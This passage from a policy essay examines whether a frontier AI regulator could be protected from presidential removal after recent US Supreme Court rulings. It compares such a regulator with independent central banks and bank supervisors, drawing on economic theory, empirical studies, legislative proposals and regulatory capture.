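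If Congress passed Lumiere's plan anyway, the commission would probably survive and lose only its members' protection from removal by the president. When the Supreme Court finds a removal rule unconstitutional, it usually strikes out that rule and leaves the rest of the law standing. The president might then control a powerful licensing body that Congress had created because it would be independent. Drafters could add a clause that cancels the licensing power if the protection is struck down. Under Poulos's plan, if courts don't allow removal protection, the authority would instead rely on dedicated funding, staggered terms, binding standards for its decisions and a parallel set of state regulators.

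One workaround is to have the Fed regulate AI, since it already has the protection. The majority in *Cook* discourages this in a footnote, writing that "we do not suggest that Congress could" give the Fed more regulatory powers that are "attenuated from monetary policy". The Court only withholds its approval, which isn't quite a ban, but approving AI models has so little to do with interest rates that it would be a poor test case. The Fed can presumably still examine how banks use AI, since the Court upheld its existing enforcement powers.

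The attempt could also hurt the Fed. Sotomayor asks what happens to the exception if Congress adds functions that the early banks never had, and the majority doesn't answer. If the Fed refused an AI company a licence, the company would have a strong reason to raise that question in court.

### What Congress can still do

The ruling in *Slaughter* leaves room for bodies that only investigate and inform. Congress could set up an office, led by someone the president can't fire, that tests models and reports its findings to Congress, much as the Government Accountability Office examines federal agencies. The office could not block a release, and it might not be able to force a company to hand over a model, because the Court counted the FTC's investigations of businesses among the activities that belong to the executive. Voluntary access, which is roughly what government testers have now, would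 be legally safer but would let a company withhold its most worrying model.

Congress can still fund a regulator with real powers outside the annual budget. In *CFPB v. CFSA* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld, by 7 votes to 2, a law that lets the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw its money from the Fed. But such funding does not protect an agency from the president. In February 2025 Russell Vought, whom Trump had made the bureau's acting director, declined to take its next payment. Even the protection from Congress lasts only while a majority there supports it. In July 2025 Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by nearly half.

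A fixed term does not by itself protect an official from being fired. The Supreme Court explains in another footnote to *Cook* that, without removal protection, the end date of a term only limits how long an official can serve. The president could fire a commissioner with a 14-year term in the first week, but would still need the Senate to confirm a replacement. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes ways to strengthen this check. Congress could require a quorum before the agency acts, which would give the Senate some control because it can leave seats empty. Congress could also require a supermajority vote, so that the president's party needs support from at least one member outside it.

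Under these rules, a president could leave the commission unable to decide anything by firing its minority members. If companies need approval before release, the president could block every new frontier model this way without persuading any commissioner. If companies may release models unless the commission objects, the president could use the same method to ensure that none are blocked.

Rules about how an agency decides look more promising. The Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies, such as public comment on proposed rules. A statute could name the tests a model must pass, require written reasons, and let courts overturn a decision that ignored the evidence. The president could still fire a commissioner who refused to approve a model, but the replacement would have to defend the approval in court. This works only if the law is specific, but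 tests written into a statute could soon be out of date.

Staff who test AI models may keep more job protection than the commissioners who vote on the results. The Court did not decide whether the president can directly dismiss "inferior officers", who work under an agency's head, or whether ordinary civil servants keep their job protections. Sotomayor fears that the majority's reasoning applies to them too. If it doesn't, Congress could have career staff sign and publish their findings on each model, so that a commissioner could overrule those findings only in public.

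Sunstein also suggests the president could publicly agree to respect for-cause protection. He admits nobody could enforce this but thinks it could still be important. It would at least make a dismissal politically damaging. But this is the kind of promise Kydland and Prescott warned about. A president would find it easiest to make before the commission had refused anything, and would be tempted to break it when the commission blocked a model the president wanted released.

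### Private bodies and states

Thomas instead concludes from *Slaughter* that, because every federal supervisor is now under political control, the independent body should be a private, nonprofit board whose members the president can't fire. Members would serve staggered terms, each longer than a president's.

The board could not regulate on its own, though. US courts don't allow a private body's rules to bind companies without government approval. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC could review the decision, and an AI body that blocked a release with immediate effect would invite the same challenge. A government supervisor would therefore approve the board's rules and budget and could veto new members. The president couldn't remove the board but could influence it through the supervisor, whom he can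 remove. Thomas wants the supervisor to give reasons and face judicial review, which would make interference slower and more visible but would not prevent it.

Another risk is that courts might treat the board as an agency if the government appointed it. This happened to the private body that oversees US auditors. The SEC appointed its members, and in 2010 the Supreme Court struck down part of their protection from being removed.

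Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, wants to keep federal officials further away. He argues that AI companies already publish safety frameworks and test results but lack an outside standard and auditors to check whether the companies meet it. His model is accounting. The profession's own bodies created an international standards committee in 1973. In 2001 it became a board of full-time members who had given up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009, a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments but has had no other power over the organization. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

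But by Gadinis's own account, the accountants reformed because the SEC refused to recognise their rules until they did. Governments also made the standards compulsory. A private AI board would need someone to press it to reform and to make its standards compulsory, and in Washington that official would again work for the president. State governments could do it instead, or insurers and large customers could refuse to deal with companies that failed an audit.

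The limits in *Slaughter* apply only to the federal government, so a state could protect its AI regulators from dismissal by the governor if its own constitution allowed it. California, New York and Illinois already require large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents, as Poulos notes. But Congress can override state law. Lumiere's framework would replace state transparency rules with a single federal standard, while Poulos would let states go further than the federal government.

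### The bills in Congress and the European Union

None of the main bills in Congress would create an independent regulator, and none has become law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each put a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies. The bills would give clearer legal powers to the department that improvised in June, whose secretary the president can fire at will. None would override stronger state laws, so states could still create a more independent regulator.

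Thomas would also put his proposed supervisor in the Commerce Department, even though the department tends to promote industry. The government's AI testing centre is already there, and he argues that a regulator will follow the party in power wherever it is placed.

The European Union protects its central bank's independence by treaty but has given no AI regulator similar protection. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the companies behind these models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. The AI Act leaves most other AI systems to national authorities, which it requires to act independently and impartially. The AI Office has no comparable separation from the commissioners above it. Commissioners may not take instructions from national governments, but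 they are politicians, and the European Parliament can vote the whole Commission out of office.

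## Does the case for independent central banks carry over to AI?

A US state or an EU country could lawfully protect its AI regulators from dismissal much as the law protects central bankers, though Congress probably couldn't. Whether this protection would help depends partly on whether governments find it as hard to keep promises about AI as promises about inflation.

### Would a government keep a promise to be strict?

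There is no standard economic model of this problem for AI, so this example uses invented numbers. A government announces that it will block any AI model whose developer has skimped on safety work. A finished model is worth $10 billion to society, including $5 billion in profit for the developer. The safety work costs the developer $2 billion and cuts the expected harm, all of which falls on other people, from $6 billion to $1 billion.

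If the developer believes the threat, it does the work, because earning 3 is better than earning nothing. Society gains 10 − 1 − 2 = 7. But suppose the developer skips the work and finishes the model anyway. Society then gains 10 − 6 = 4 if the model is released and nothing if it is blocked, so a government that wants the best for its citizens will allow the release. The developer can foresee this, just as people who build houses on Kydland and Prescott's flood plain can foresee that the government will protect them. It therefore skips the work and earns 5, and society gains 4.

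A regulator who counts each unit of harm twice would value the unsafe model at 10 − 12 = −2 and block it, so the developer would do the safety work. This regulator is the counterpart of Rogoff's conservative central banker and has the same drawback: it would still block the riskier model in an emergency that leaves no time for safety work, when society might want that model released.

Without rivalry between countries, time inconsistency is a problem here only for moderately dangerous models. If the expected harm were 12, an ordinary government would block the model, and the developer would know it. But if blocking the model lets another country pull ahead, for a loss of 3, the government would rather allow the release and lose 2, so its threat to block is again not credible. An approaching election can have the same effect, since a minister who expects half the harm to arrive after leaving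 office will count 12 as 6. That is ordinary short-sightedness, though, and a long term of office is a remedy for it even where there is no time inconsistency.

The nearest published argument concerns bank regulation. Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth (2020), in *Does regulatory and supervisory independence affect financial stability?*, consider a politically controlled regulator that orders banks to write off a minimum share of their bad loans. Banks may expect the regulator to relent before an election, when governments want credit to flow, so the banks have less reason to clean up their books.

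But an AI regulator would have to make a trade-off on the public's behalf that central bankers don't face in the standard theory. Expected inflation brings no extra output, so a central bank that holds inflation at 2 percent isn't choosing how rich the country will be in the long run. In the AI example, by contrast, society still gets 4 from a lax policy that everybody expected. Strict policy can also have lasting drawbacks, such as delaying a useful medical model by years.

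Governments may also break promises by being stricter than they announced. After a serious accident, voters might demand a ban that covers even developers who followed all the rules. In the example, a developer who must spend 2 for a chance of earning 5 needs to be at least 40 percent sure of approval. Otherwise it builds nothing, and society loses a model worth 7. An official with a secure job could stick to the announced rules despite public anger, but one chosen for being unusually cautious might be the first to abandon them. Rogoff's remedy suits monetary policy because the inflation bias always runs the same way, so a government knows what sort of person to appoint. It is less useful for AI, where mistakes run both ways, and more depends on having clear rules and officials whose jobs are secure enough for them to follow those rules.

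### Which decisions suit unelected officials?

Alan Blinder, the Fed's vice chair from 1994 to 1996, noticed that his usual defence of the Fed's independence applied just as well to many other policies. Tax policy and protecting the ozone layer also involve technical judgments and long-term consequences, yet politicians decide both. In *Is Government Too Political?* (1997), Blinder suggests asking how much a decision depends on expertise and how much on values, whether it needs a long time horizon, and whether it affects most people in similar ways or helps some groups at the expense of others.

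Decisions about frontier AI clearly need a long horizon and a lot of expertise. They do worse on the last test, because refusing a licence costs one company a fortune and granting it may put other people out of work. Blinder admits that such cases are a "genuine dilemma". Lobbying is fiercest where there are identifiable winners and losers, which is a reason to keep politicians out of these decisions, but choosing who should lose is a value judgment, which is a reason to involve them.

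Alesina and Tabellini, in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), approach the choice through incentives. A politician needs to perform just well enough to win the next election, while a senior official wants to look as able as possible to peers and future employers. In their model the result of a policy is the sum of the policymaker's talent, effort and luck. Let $v$ be the variance of talent and $n$ the variance of luck. If winning office and being thought talented are each worth 1, the reward for a little more effort is

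$$\text{official: } \frac{v}{v+n}, \qquad \text{politician: } \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi(v+n)}}.$$

For technical work, where some people are much better than others, $v$ is large. That gives the official more reason to work hard and the politician less, which fits the practice of leaving interest rates to central bankers. More luck weakens both incentives, and Alesina and Tabellini conclude that poor monitoring is no reason to prefer either one. But in their formulas the official's incentive falls faster. With $v=1$, raising $n$ from 0 to 3 cuts it from 1 to 0.25, while the politician's falls from 0.40 to 0.20. Luck probably matters a great deal in AI safety, because a careless regulator could go ten years without a disaster and a good one could have a disaster in its first year.

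Alesina and Tabellini reply that an official's professional peers can judge technical work better than voters can. This holds for central bankers, whose peers include many academic economists. But the people best able to judge an AI regulator may well work for the companies it regulates, and an official who wants their good opinion would then have a conflict of interest.

Alesina and Tabellini's 2008 sequel finds that politicians are the better choice when society's preferences are uncertain and flexibility is valuable, or when losers need compensation. Officials are better when time inconsistency is a problem or when vested interests have large stakes. All of these conditions seem to apply to AI, so the theory doesn't support giving officials responsibility for all of AI policy. It might support letting them test models, and perhaps decide individual approvals, while politicians decide how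 much risk to accept and what to do for workers whom AI displaces.

### What would a 2 percent target for AI look like?

An inflation target makes it easy to divide the work in this way, because anybody can compare the target with the published inflation rate. Tucker argues that a promise to pursue something vague is "hardly commitment at all". Bank regulation has both measurable and vague objectives. A law can tell banks to be prudent, or it can require them to hold equity of at least a given percentage of their assets. Only the equity requirement lets an outsider check whether the regulator has become too lenient.

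In April 2026 Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned that a new Anthropic model might "crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). Banks and hospitals could use a model like that to find and fix flaws in their software, and criminals could use it to exploit those flaws. A regulator ruling on such a model could approve it for everyone, give defenders a three-month head start, or refuse it.

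Tests can measure how many flaws the model finds and how often it agrees to write an attack. They are much less useful for predicting how many criminals would succeed, or how many hospitals would fix their systems within three months. Even a perfect forecast wouldn't determine whether to release the model, because an early release helps a software company that can repair its product in a week but may hurt a hospital with old machines that nobody can update. The phrase "acceptable risk" doesn't specify how to weigh the company's gain against the hospital's loss.

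A legislature could still try to set a numerical target, such as keeping the chance of an AI accident costing more than $10 billion below 1 in 1,000 each year. A regulator that only just met this target would have a 99 percent chance of going ten years without such an accident, while one that allowed ten times the permitted risk would have a 90 percent chance. Ten years without such an accident would therefore be almost no evidence that the regulator had met the target.

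More modest targets are easier to check. A statute could prohibit models from giving a novice working instructions for making a dangerous virus, and specify the test for compliance. That would also satisfy Tucker's demand that legislators understand what they have delegated well enough to explain it to voters. He expects they could explain an inflation target, but doubts they could explain the technical quantities in an interest-rate formula. However, companies learn to obey only the letter of precise rules. A developer could train its model to pass the specified test without removing the underlying danger. The regulator would therefore need some freedom to change the tests, which would give it back some of the discretion that the target was meant to limit.

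### Is bank supervision a better comparison?

Bank supervisors examine individual firms, order changes and punish those that don't comply, which is much closer to what an AI regulator would do than setting an interest rate. Experts disagree about how independent supervisors should be. Quintyn and Taylor argue in *Regulatory and Supervisory Independence and Financial Stability* that supervisors need independence for the same reasons monetary authorities do.

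Skinner's *The Independence of Central Bank Supervision* (2024) argues that the case for central bank independence doesn't extend to bank supervision. Supervision is coercive, since the Fed can fine a bank or bar someone from the industry. Its aims, such as keeping banks "safe and sound", are so open-ended that Congress can't tell when supervisors have overstepped. Skinner also observes that the Fed's supervision has followed the priorities of successive presidents. The Fed expanded its tools against systemic risk under Obama, eased the rules under Trump and turned to climate risk under Biden.

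The first two objections apply at least as strongly to an agency that can keep a company's main product off the market. The third could support either side. Banks can't rely on supervision that changes direction with every president, and independence is supposed to prevent those changes. But the Fed's governors had for-cause removal protection all along, and it didn't keep supervision steady. One likely reason is that the vice chair for supervision sets the agenda, so a president needs to fill only one post to change it.

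Bailey (2026), in *Central bank independence*, wants supervisors to be independent but accepts that their independence is less secure. Bailey says that no single number can capture financial stability, and that success "comes when nothing happens". Financial stability policies also affect particular businesses more directly than interest rates do, which brings more lobbying, especially when a regulator deals with individual firms. The lobbying grows as the last crisis fades from memory, although quiet years are the best time to build up defences. An AI regulator would face all these problems, and might have to start without a past crisis to show why it is needed.

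The evidence does suggest that independence helps supervisors. In a 2020 study, Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth used data on more than 3,000 banks in 43 countries between 1999 and 2019. After a reform that made supervisors more independent, non-performing loans (those that borrowers have stopped repaying on time) were lower by 2.8 percent of a bank's lending, allowing for differences in the banks and in economic conditions. Banks were no less profitable, but they lent less, which may be a drawback of the extra safety.

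*Regulatory independence and financial stability* (Sowerbutts, 2025) describes a newer version with an index for 98 countries. The index scores who appoints and dismisses the head of the agency, how long the term is, and whether the government must approve the agency's rules and budget. A one-point increase in the index is associated with a fall of 0.4 percentage points in non-performing loans. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure, which measured the effect of a whole reform. A standard index of central bank independence has no such relationship with non-performing loans. Protecting the independence of the people who set interest rates evidently does little for supervision, even though central banks often do both jobs.

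These findings are correlations, with the same weakness as the studies of inflation. Many reforms came in 2011, shortly after the financial crisis, when governments had other reasons to clean up their banks. Scores for legal independence can also mislead. Germany's supervisor scored low because it answers to the finance ministry, yet the International Monetary Fund found no sign that the ministry influenced its decisions. Turkey's supervisor had strong legal protection, but the Fund saw several ways the government could influence it.

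The larger gap for AI is that Sowerbutts and her colleagues couldn't test whether independence prevents systemic crises, because there have been too few. Their 2025 slides report that independence softened the effect of crashes in bank shares, but the result for systemic crises was not statistically significant. They also found that independence does less good where supervisors have very extensive powers. A frontier AI regulator would have extensive powers and would exist mainly to prevent rare disasters, and these are the conditions in which the evidence for independence is weakest.

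### Who protects the regulator from the industry?

When a regulator is independent of politicians, a company gains little by lobbying ministers, because they can't give the regulator orders. But the company can still lobby the regulator directly, and officials who are protected from dismissal may still hope for a job at the company. The result can be regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Independence may even make capture worse, if the politicians who can no longer interfere are the ones who would have objected.

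The FINRA-style plans are especially exposed to this. Under Thomas's design, the members elected by developers could together veto any new independent member.

As an obvious safeguard, a regulator could bar its senior staff from joining an AI developer for two years after they leave. This would deter some good recruits, since people who can test frontier models have well-paid alternatives, and the regulator might have to pay former staff during the wait. The case for such limits is also uncertain. According to the 2020 study by Fraccaroli and colleagues, evidence on the revolving door is scant, and it is more consistent with banks valuing supervisors' knowledge than with banks rewarding leniency.

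Public funding is another safeguard, but who pays may matter less than who decides the amount. A levy fixed in advance by statute gives developers little to bargain with. A fee for each approved model is worse, because the regulator would lose the fee whenever it rejected a model.

The evidence for in-house expertise is stronger. A regulator that can't run its own tests has to rely on the developer's. In research cited by Fraccaroli and colleagues, doubling the hours supervisors spent on a bank was associated with a 3-percentage-point fall in its chance of severe distress. Staff also need access to the models and enough computing power to examine them, and protection from removal provides neither.

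A second regulator can help too. In *Supervisory Governance, Capture and Non-Performing Loans*, Fraccaroli sets out the argument that two supervisors are harder to capture than one. In AI, one agency could test models while another decided whether to allow their release, as long as the testers could publish results that the other agency found inconvenient.

The public can't tell from any of this whether capture has happened. In a second speech, *The institutional form of independent central banks*, Bailey (2026) says that some critics find central banks too close to finance, while financial firms complain that regulation has gone too far. He concedes that attacks from both sides don't prove a central bank right. An AI regulator would need to publish the reasons for its decisions and its test results, except for details that would help an attacker, so that outsiders could judge for themselves.

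### Who chooses the goal?

A more basic objection is that a powerful central regulator would cut short arguments that a democracy ought to have. How much danger to accept for faster medical progress and whether to slow down when a rival country won't are political questions that a ruling by seven experts doesn't settle.

Blinder in effect replies that delegation can force politicians to answer these questions openly. He imagined an independent tax authority and said Congress would have to tell it what to tax and how far to redistribute income. Congress now answers such questions only implicitly, through many inconsistent provisions. He wanted the authority to explain its decisions in more detail than the Fed does, and Congress to be able to take back the authority's power. An AI statute could likewise say which harms count, how much delay is acceptable, and whether the regulator may consider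 competition with other countries. The experts would then apply those choices to each model.

This is a good reply if legislators make the political choices themselves. They may prefer not to, because a law that only requires AI to be "safe" spares them a difficult vote and leaves the regulator to take the blame. Some political choices will still arise when the regulator applies the law, as the example of the hospital with old machines shows.

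A citizens' assembly could help set the regulator's goal. This is a group of randomly chosen members of the public who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Its members don't face re-election, and most have no prospect of a job at an AI company. The assembly would be better suited to advising on how much risk is tolerable than to judging a new model every few weeks. But voters can't remove its members either, so the legislature would still have to adopt its advice and answer for the result.

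The public has had decades to get used to low inflation as a goal, while its views on AI are still forming. A legislature would therefore need to revisit an AI regulator's goal fairly often, and each revision would give developers another chance to lobby for a weaker goal.
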